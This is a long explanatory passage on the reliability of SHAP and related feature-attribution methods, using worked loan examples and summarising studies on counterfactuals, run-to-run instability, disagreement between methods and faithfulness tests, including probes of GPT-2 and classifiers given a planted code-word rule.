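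For the bank's decision, the new scores are 1 for late payments and 0 for debt. For the additive model, which declines anyone with either problem, both scores are 1/2. The new scores therefore distinguish the two models, which ordinary SHAP could not do. But they don't always show which changes would alter a prediction. Suppose the bank keeps its formula and raises the limit to 50, so that it declines only people with both problems. Each feature again gets 1/2, but the applicant now needs to clear only one problem to be approved, whereas under the additive model they had to clear both. Turning the sets of features into scores loses this difference. The additive model has two abductive explanations with one feature each, and the bank's formula with the higher limit has one explanation that contains both features.

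The guarantee is also very strict. A group of features that fixes the output for all but one of a million possible inputs gets no credit, just like a group with no effect. For numerical outputs, the analyst must decide how large a difference counts as a change. For complex models, checking the guarantee on every possible input takes too much computation, so nuSHAP, the software that implements the idea, can report only that it found no counterexample in a sample of inputs.

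Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on ten tables and a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how well the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average agreement was 0.84 on a table of flower measurements, about 0.7 on a second table, below 0.6 on the other eight, and close to zero on the digits. They conclude that the results have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the two tables with the highest agreement. Where the rankings differ, the comparison can't show which is better, because each tool computes a different quantity.

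### Is SHAP answering a different question?

The obvious reply to the critics is that a SHAP score explains how far a prediction is from an average, not what suffices for the prediction. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) similarly distinguish attribution methods, which split a prediction into contributions from each feature, from methods that construct alternative inputs.

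The regression tree supports the reply. Its scores are the average of four comparisons, one for each possible input:

| Compared with | Output there | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The calculation is correct. Feature 1 raises the output in the first comparison and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so its credit cancels. Feature 2 gets its credit from the first comparison, where revealing it before feature 1 changes the output by 2. The model uses feature 2 whenever feature 1 is 0, so it relies on both features in the sense defined by Fisher and colleagues.

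But anyone who relies on this reply can no longer read a zero as "this feature didn't matter" or a high score as "this feature decided the case." Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the reading of zero as no contribution to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of the method. The researchers in the cancer trial study read their zeros in much the same way. Vidal and Ferry themselves list misleading importance among the known limitations of Shapley-based scores. The reply justifies using the scores to account for a difference, but not the common practice of presenting them as a ranking of what mattered for one decision.

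Létoffé and colleagues quote a weaker defence, from a study that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but justifies using it by its record in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and they want other researchers to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but not all of that work needs reassessing. If a study used SHAP to compare predictions with an average, and its use was described that way, it needs no correction on these grounds.

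### Naming a change that flips the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* answers the applicant's question directly. As Vidal and Ferry define it, it is the closest feasible input that gets a different decision:

$$x^{\text{cf}} = \underset{x' \text{ feasible}}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Here h is the decision and d measures how much effort the change takes. For the bank's formula with a limit of 30, the counterfactual is the same application without late payments. For the additive model, it is an application with neither problem. Anyone with access to the model can check either claim by running the model once, without choosing a baseline.

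The analyst must choose which changes are feasible and what counts as close. An applicant can pay off debt this month but can't undo last year's late payments. If only the debt can change, the bank's formula has no counterfactual, because clearing the debt gives exactly 30 and approval requires less. An analyst who saw that SHAP gives 30 points to debt might wrongly conclude that clearing it would be enough. According to Vidal and Ferry, a good counterfactual should also change few features, resemble a realistic record and still work after small changes to the input or the model.

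Finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction can be hard for complex models. Common search methods follow the model's slope downhill, and Vidal and Ferry warn that these may stop at a change far larger than necessary or miss a feasible one. For collections of decision trees, exact methods encode the trees and the limits on the applicant's actions as constraints in an optimisation problem. The solver can then prove that no smaller change would work.

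A counterfactual describes the model's inputs, and changing one input in real life may change others. Someone who takes a second job to pay off debt also changes the income and employment fields. Some researchers therefore search over actions instead of features and use a causal model to work out how each action would change the application, but this again requires knowing the causal graph, with all the difficulties that involves. A program that returns a single counterfactual also mentions only one of the two problems when the limit is 50, even though clearing either would be enough.

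### Useful advice can't always be stable

People who choose an explanation method often want similar applicants to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this can conflict with giving useful advice. They treat an explanation as an arrow that shows which way to change the features. A method is *recourse sensitive* if the arrow points towards a change that would achieve enough of what the person wants, whenever such a change is within reach. It is *robust* if a small change in the person's features never changes the arrow abruptly. For any reasonable measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method can have both properties.

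A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the model be f(x) = x², and suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. Moving right works if (x + 2)² − x² is at least 1, which means x ≥ −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works if x ≤ 0.75. So the arrow has to point left for anyone below −0.75 and right for anyone above 0.75. If the arrow changes continuously with x, its length must be zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can succeed by moving in either direction, and an arrow of zero length doesn't give them one.

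For the same model, with x = 0 as the baseline, the SHAP score is x², which is never negative. If a positive score is read as advice to increase x, it misleads someone at −3, who can only raise the output by decreasing x. Interventional SHAP scores with fixed background data change smoothly whenever the model does, so for some continuous models they must give someone the wrong direction. Fokkema and colleagues find these failures near the points where the right advice switches. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their own theorem, which covers complete and linear methods, is different because it applies at any example, provided the class of models is rich enough.

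Fokkema and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which a program accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If both are equally grey, either darkening or lightening the background would help. If the background is slightly darker than the person, the advice should be to darken it further. In an almost identical portrait with a slightly lighter background, the advice should be to lighten it. They ran SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods on two rejected portraits. For one portrait, LIME with automatic image regions and the gradient methods gave usable advice, but SHAP did not. No method gave usable advice for the other.

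Counterfactual explanations always satisfy the first property, so their advice can change abruptly between similar inputs. Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability before usefulness. That seems right for a declined loan applicant, because two similar applicants who get different advice can both still get the loan. The advice changes smoothly if the nearest acceptable input is always unique. This is true when the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. Linear models meet this condition, but few complex models do.

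Reporting every direction that works, instead of picking one, also reduces the conflict. As a person's features change gradually, options join or leave the list, so the advice doesn't have to switch from one option to its opposite. With a limit of 50, the bank would tell the applicant that clearing either the late payments or the debt is enough.

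## Do repeated runs and different methods give the same scores?

If the bank runs SHAP twice on the same application, the two lists of reasons can differ even though the model and its prediction haven't changed. This is because most SHAP software randomly samples the background rows and, for models with many features, the feature groups. Retraining the model can also change the scores, because the new model may predict just as well while relying on different features. Switching from SHAP to another method, such as LIME, can change them too.

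Exact computation evaluates every group of features against a fixed set of background rows, so it returns the same scores each time. This removes the variation from sampling, but the scores can still change when someone retrains the model or picks a different method.

### How a few background rows can reorder the reasons

With all 100 applicants as background data, the declined applicant's late payments score 35 and high debt scores 29. Suppose the bank has many thousands of customers in the same proportions and draws only ten of them as background. A sample with eight clean records, one person with only late payments and one with only high debt gives scores of 38 for late payments and 29 for debt. A sample with eight clean records and two people with only late payments gives 32 and 34, so debt becomes the main reason. Debt ranks first in about 19% of random samples of ten, but in fewer than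 1% of random samples of 100.

Neither score changed by more than 6 points between the two samples, but the features are only 6 points apart on the full data. If the full-data scores had been 60 and 5, changes of this size would not have changed the order. Rankings are therefore least reliable when several features have similar scores.

### Two ways to measure agreement

People usually read only the top few features, so researchers often compare rankings instead of scores. *Top-3 overlap* is the number of features that appear in both top-three lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if the lists contain the same three features in any order, 0.5 if they share two, and 0 if they share none.

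*Rank-biased overlap* compares the whole ranking and gives more weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell + p^{\,d}, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{d}$$

Here d is the number of features and A_ℓ is the share of the first ℓ places that the two lists have in common. Suppose one run ranks four features in the order late payments, debt, income, age. The table compares this ranking with three possible rankings from a second run.

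| Second run | Top-3 overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| debt, late payments, income, age | 1 | 0.75 |
| late payments, debt, age, income | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| debt, late payments, age, income | 0.5 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the shares A₁ to A₄ are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1, and p is 0.75. The change of leading feature in the first row does not affect top-3 overlap, and the swap further down the ranking in the second row barely changes rank-biased overlap.

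### One model, explained five times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of sampling and retraining separately. They used two small datasets, German Credit (988 loan applicants) and Diabetes (392 patients), and two large ones, ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

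To measure variation from sampling, the researchers kept the trained model fixed and explained its prediction for each person in the test set with five random seeds. Each seed drew a new background of 100 rows, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. To measure variation from retraining, they changed the training seed and kept the explainer's settings fixed. Five runs give ten pairs of runs to compare for each person.

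Retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on the small datasets and less on the large ones. With the model fixed, the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, had the highest rates of disagreement. Two runs produced different sets of top-three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading feature differed in 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% on German Credit. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and the software evaluated all 1,024 groups of them, so the disagreement must come from the sampling of background rows. German Credit has 16 features, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of their 65,536 groups, so the sampling of groups and of background rows both contributed there.

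Comparing the scores' numerical values would not have revealed any of this. Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between each pair of attributions and compared it with the distance between two partly random divisions of a fixed total. Almost no pair was farther apart than this reference distance. The test is lenient because, with ten features, the reference distance is about 0.12 on a probability scale, and much smaller changes can reorder features whose scores are close.

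Their most striking case is applicant 187 in German Credit, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run listed the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another listed savings, checking account status and credit history. Across five runs, the scores varied as follows:

| Feature | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
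|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But the bank couldn't tell from a single run whether an applicant's top three features were stable, and the model's confidence didn't help in this case.

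LIME also varies between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning LIME changes its ranking more than sorting a numerical feature into bins does.

### Stable scores for a different comparison

One way to make the scores more consistent across runs is to summarise the training data with k-means clustering, which groups similar records and replaces each group with a representative row. The groups are much the same each time, so the scores are too.

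However, the representative rows can leave out uncommon combinations. If we summarise the 100 loan applicants with a single row, the averages are 0.15 for late payments and 0.10 for debt. The SHAP software rounds each average to the nearest value in the data, which gives a clean record. The analyst has then changed the baseline, probably unintentionally, and every run returns scores of 40 and 30 instead of the 35 and 29 that the full data give.

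For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that scores computed with a clustered background agreed with each other, but their top three features differed from those for the full training data in 89% of comparisons. With a background of random rows, the top three differed in 6%.

### After retraining

A model can often predict equally well from either of two correlated features, so retraining can switch it from one to the other and reverse their SHAP ranking.

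*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports reversals of this kind across 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Tumour perimeter and tumour area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. This matters little to a doctor who treats both as measures of size, but it matters more if a study names perimeter as a key predictor and area as a minor one. The correlated features could share one score, as Cickovic and Serafino recommend.

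The swaps are not always between near-duplicates. In the appendix to *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), the two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important predictors in one model of Framingham heart study data, but at the bottom in some other models in the same ensemble.

How stable a model's scores look also depends on the measure of stability. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of training runs for each type of model, using 47 features. A linear model had the most stable full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, because most of their reshuffling was among features with almost no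 influence. The overlap was 0.38 for a basic neural network and averaged 0.44 between different types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that models of different types can make the same predictions but have different SHAP attributions.

None of this is an error in SHAP. The declined applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, not of other models the bank might have trained. Anyone drawing conclusions about borrowers in general should check whether a finding still holds after the model is retrained.

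### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

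Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and used them to compare SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods on four datasets spanning tables, text and images. They ran the sampling-based methods with enough samples for the results to settle, so most of the remaining disagreement came from differences between the methods.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, SHAP and LIME agreed closely when they scored whole regions (rank correlation 0.90), but two slope-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

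The researchers then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option. Their reasons included its theoretical basis, its fit with their intuition and its popularity for tabular data. Of the 14 who had seen such conflicts at work, half resolved them with personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to do so.

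Later work by Sarpong and Commey argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because they measure different things. In the model 10 + 30L + 50DJ from the previous section, SHAP and a slope-based method are both calculated correctly but rank late payments differently. SHAP ranks late payments first because it splits the 50 points between debt and the job change. The slope-based method ranks them last because it gives debt and the job change the full 50 points each.

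According to *GRANITE* (2026), methods disagree mainly because they treat interactions and correlated features differently. It proposes dividing the data into regions where these differences matter less. In the example, we could separate applicants who changed jobs from those who did not. The formula would then be a plain sum within each group, and the two methods would agree about late payments and debt. The drawback is that each region needs a separate explanation.

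Some people who use explanations don't mind when they conflict. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* and showed them alerts with conflicting explanations. Most were untroubled as long as the alert itself was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. The examination gives them a second source of information, which a declined loan applicant doesn't have.

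### More rows, more runs

The simplest remedy is a larger background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network on intensive-care records and computed SHAP values 100 times at each of several background sizes. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores for age from 153 to 11. The order of the features became more consistent but still varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means neighbouring features always kept their order, agreement rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

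The middle of the ranking was the least stable part. This may be partly because the measure divides the ranking into quarters, and a feature in a middle quarter can move up or down out of it.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, using 1,600 rows reduced top-three disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%, but even a run with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. On Diabetes, they could use all 313 training rows and every group of features, and the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, differences remained in about 9 to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks even with the full background, because the software still sampled the groups of features.

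Tree SHAP scores tree models without sampling groups of features. Hwang and colleagues also used sampling methods on their tree models, to treat all models alike, so a bank with a tree model could avoid some of the variation they measured by using Tree SHAP. It would still have to keep the background data fixed, and retraining could still change the scores.

When exact computation is impractical, an analyst can repeat the run and report a range for each score, as in the table for applicant 187. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, go further and test whether a feature's lead is larger than the sampling error. If the test fails for features i and j, they estimate how many samples each one needs:

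$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

The σ² terms are the variances of single samples, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Halving the gap between two scores quadruples the number of samples needed to rank them, and no number of samples can rank two features whose true scores are equal. In a test on German Credit, the method could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the applicants. When the method cannot rank features, it is more honest to report them as tied.

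These tests cover sampling error for one trained model. To include variation from training, *RoSHAP* (2026) refits the model on random resamples of the data and summarises the distribution of scores. In one simulation with ten features that mattered, SHAP scores from a single fit ranked only four of them in the top 12, and the strongest scored almost zero. The repeated fits identified the ten more consistently. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) instead proposes intervals that need no retraining, and checks whether they are wider where retraining changes the scores more.

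### What a φ-Table adds

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds regression statistics to a global SHAP ranking. The method selects the features with the largest average absolute scores, then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. The table reports each feature's SHAP importance beside its regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports how well the regression matches the model and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

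Three rows from their example, a model of Californian house prices, show the benefit:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but its interval includes zero, so the table shows no clear direction for its effect on the predicted price. A feature can rank high without having an overall direction, for instance if both high and low values raise the prediction.

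The method so far covers only regression models, and its linear summary can be poor when the model is far from linear. The intervals are for the regression coefficients, not the SHAP scores. They are calculated with the trained model and the selected features held fixed, so they don't show whether average occupancy would still rank second with a new background sample or a retrained model.

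## Do the scores match the effects of direct interventions on a model?

Different runs and methods can produce the same ranking even when it misrepresents the model. To check the scores, we have to change something and see whether the output changes as they predict. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the way the model produces its output. Researchers test it by removing or adding features in order of score, retraining the model without its top features, planting a rule for the model to follow, or explaining a model of a system with known equations.

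### Deleting features in order of score

A *deletion test* masks features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with everything masked and reveals the features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under its output curve.

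The two tests can disagree even for a small model. Take 10 + 30L + 50DJ from earlier, where J is a recent job change. For an applicant with all three problems, who scores 90, SHAP gives 30 points to late payments and 25 each to debt and the job change. With the clean record supplying the replacement values, the outputs are:

| Order | As features are deleted | As features are inserted |
|---|---|---|
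| Late payments, debt, job change (SHAP's order) | 60, 10, 10 | 40, 40, 90 |
| Debt, late payments, job change | 40, 10, 10 | 10, 40, 90 |
| Debt, job change, late payments | 40, 40, 10 | 10, 60, 90 |

The only other possible orders swap debt with the job change. SHAP's order does best on insertion. The order that does best on deletion does worst on insertion, so the tests don't identify one correct ranking.

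### Why a deletion test can be circular

Every output in that table is also an entry in the value function that SHAP averaged to get its scores. A test that masks features the way the explanation did therefore partly checks the scores against the numbers that produced them. A good result shows that the averaging kept useful information, but not that a clean record, or a black square in a photograph, is a sensible substitute for missing information.

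*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that scoring each feature by zeroing it and recording the change in probability should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests that measure the same change. This can fail when features interact. In the credit example, debt and the job change have the largest effects on their own, but deleting both first gives the third row, which is the worst of the three on deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. A ranking found that way will do well on those curves, so its success is weak evidence that it describes the model.

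Changing the replacement values removes the circularity, but the expected ranking then depends on the intervention. Suppose a linear model adds 5 points for each late payment and 1 point for each thousand of debt, and an applicant has 2 late payments and a debt of 20 thousand. Setting the features to zero removes 10 points for late payments and 20 for debt, so debt should rank first. If the test instead adds the same random noise to both inputs, late payments change the output five times as much as debt does, so they should rank first.

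Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. When zeros replace the deleted features, the best methods on the deletion test include Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which masks parts of the input and records the change in the output. When uniform noise replaces them, the best method is saliency, which scores each feature by the model's slope with respect to that feature. The researchers also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 image network and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement.

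Insertion rankings were more stable, but misleadingly so, because methods that quickly made the image resemble the network's normal inputs did well whatever the replacement was. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the training data.

### Retraining without the top features

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. The analyst masks the top-ranked features in every record, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall a lot. In the original experiments, many popular methods did no better than random rankings.

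Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that much of this failure comes from the test. One reason is Fisher and colleagues' objection to retraining. If the bank's model uses only late payments, and these always occur together with high debt, the retrained model can use debt instead. The test then marks a correct explanation as worthless.

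Negative scores cause a similar error. A feature that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score, so a test that removes the highest-scoring features first leaves it in place. In an image, the remaining pixels may still outline the object, which lets the new network recognise the class. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work.

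Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and masking the rest. The retrained model should stay accurate if the explanation identified the features the original model used. In the duplicate example, keeping late payments preserves the accuracy, as it should. But keeping debt would preserve it equally well, so the test can't show which of the two the original model used. They also propose a version that retrains only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes it about 100 times faster. This version leaves most of the original network unchanged, which partly answers the objection that retraining tests a different model.

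They also object to choosing new replacement values for the test, because an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline. This objection is fair for SHAP, since scores that correctly compare an applicant with the average customer can fail a test that compares the applicant with zero. An analyst can use the explanation's baseline in the test, which makes the test somewhat circular, or use other values and risk marking down correct scores. Reporting both results is more informative than choosing one. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible results about which method is most faithful, and this difficulty may help explain why.

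### A chaotic system with known sensitivities

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system whose true sensitivities can be calculated. The Lorenz-63 equations are a simplified model of a fluid moving as it is heated, and meteorologists use them as a standard example of chaos. Three numbers describe the state at any time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

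The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then explained its forecasts with seven methods, including exact Shapley values, which take little computation for three features.

Even when the equations are known, there is more than one right answer. In the second equation, raising x by one unit changes the growth rate of y by 28 − z, which is 18 when z is 10. But if x is currently 0, it contributes nothing to the growth rate compared with a state where every variable is zero. Compared with a state where x is −5 and the other variables are the same, it contributes 90.

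Higgs and colleagues therefore calculated three references from the equations, each designed for one family of methods:

| Reference | Methods it is designed for |
|---|---|
| Effect of a tiny change in the input | Saliency |
| That effect times the input's current value | Slope times input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Effects added up along a line from the average state, times the distance moved | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

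Each family of scores came closest to its own reference. Apart from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs depended less on the choice of reference, with agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 when matched and 0.65 to 0.76 when not. A researcher would therefore think Shapley values had succeeded if the reference was the average state, but failed if it was the effects of tiny changes.

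Each reference applies an existing method's formula to the true equations, so a good match shows that the network learned roughly the right sensitivities, but not that one formula is better than another. The result for Shapley values is a little more independent, because they are calculated by averaging over groups of features and are still similar to a reference that uses the Integrated Gradients formula.

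A poor match can result from an error in the network. Saliency is the network's own slope, so if it differs from the slope of the equations, the network has learned the wrong slope. The explanations generally matched their references least well in the stable regions of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow much there, so a network can forecast well even if its sensitivities are wrong. The Bank of England simulation had the same weakness.

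### Changing a language model from the inside

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests the scores by changing values inside a language model. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to convert that list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then to rebuild the original list from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

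They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features attached to its seventh layer. The texts were sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. They trained two *probes*, small classifiers that predict the label from the autoencoder's features. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP and two slope-based methods to explain the probes' output.

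A feature's effect was measured by changing its value, rebuilding GPT-2's internal numbers and letting the model continue. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero, and *steering* adds a fixed amount to it. The effect is the change in how much more likely "wonderful" is than "awful" as GPT-2's next word.

All three methods reduce to the same formula on the linear probe, so it can't be used to compare them. For the neural network probe, the table shows rank correlations between each method's scores and the effects measured by steering, across 116 features.

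| Method | Agreement with SHAP | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | – | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Slope times input | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Size of the probe's weights | 0.00 | −0.01 | – |

The two slope-based methods agreed with each other even more closely, at 0.80. The matches with measured effects were much weaker, and none of the matches in direction was statistically distinguishable from zero. The matches in size are also fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random sets of 20 features, no single result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

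### How much of the gap comes from the probe?

The scores explain the probe, but the interventions act on GPT-2, so a correct score could look like an error if a feature affects the probe's output but not GPT-2's. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the scores reveal which features affect GPT-2's output.

The linear probe's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects on GPT-2, so the probe had picked up some of the right directions. SHAP scores for the same probe had a correlation of −0.05. Differences between the probe and GPT-2 can't explain this drop, because both correlations are for the same probe.

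The more likely cause is the averaging of signed scores. In the additive credit model 10 + 40L + 30D, with all 100 applicants as background data, each applicant's score for late payments is 40 times the difference between that applicant's L and the average L. These scores average exactly zero over the same 100 applicants, although late payments always raise the risk. The study averaged signed scores over 2,000 sentences, with a background of 100 sentences from the same dataset. These scores should also mostly cancel, so the sign of their average should depend largely on which sentences were sampled.

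Scores for individual sentences don't cancel in this way, and they matched the direction of the ablation effects better than the averaged scores did. Among features active in a sentence, their average correlation with the ablation effects was still weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

The mismatch between the probe and GPT-2 may account for much of the rest, as may the use of "wonderful" and "awful" to represent the sentiment of a whole review. Measuring the same interventions on the probe would separate these causes. This would hardly need an experiment because the probe is linear, so adding an amount to a feature changes the output by that amount times the feature's weight.

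The study's warning about agreement holds whatever the cause, because all three methods explain the same probe and use the same background. They could agree even if the probe were unrelated to how GPT-2 works.

### Adding and removing a sentiment word

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They checked whether the scores ranked changed features above randomly chosen ones, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks a random one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

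SHAP reached 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment, which is barely better than guessing. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

Word position may also explain the low scores after deletions. The scores describe the model's state at the end of the sentence, where the added clauses always are, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. An experiment that deleted words only from the end of sentences would help separate the effect of deletion from the effect of position. Until someone runs it, a low score after a deletion is poor evidence that no feature carried the word's meaning.

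### Planted rules and pairs of words

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) audits language models that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing any text. This makes running the model on hundreds of masked versions of an input practical. Delaunay used up to 512 combinations of kept and deleted words, which covers every combination for texts of up to nine words and a sample for longer ones.

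The audit's deletion tests give a rough idea of how much circularity matters. In one small model that classifies how two sentences relate, deleting the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's answer by an average of 0.66, compared with 0.20 for random words. Replacing the same words with a placeholder lowered it by 0.58 and 0.30, respectively. SHAP's lead over random words shrank from 0.46 to about 0.29. The placeholder is unfamiliar to the model, so circularity does not explain all of the shrinkage.

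In a stricter test, Delaunay gave the models routine medical notes with a planted rule, such as "if the note mentions the code word 'saffron', classify it as immediate". When a model followed the rule, the code word should rank first. The table shows the proportion of top-ranked words that were code words, across six models.

| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
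| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Deleting one word at a time often misses the code words when any one of them is enough, as with duplicate features in the loan example. SHAP finds the code words, which is good evidence that it can find the words that drive a decision, at least when the rule is explicit and the model follows it.

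But SHAP gives the two words about equal credit whether the rule requires either or both. To tell the rules apart, we need a *pairwise interaction score*, which measures how far the effect of two features together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley interaction index averages this over every group S of the other features:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

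With only two features, this is the pattern strength calculated earlier. The bank's formula gives 40, which is positive because the two problems reinforce each other. The model that returns 80 for either problem or both gives −70, which is negative because one problem makes the other redundant.

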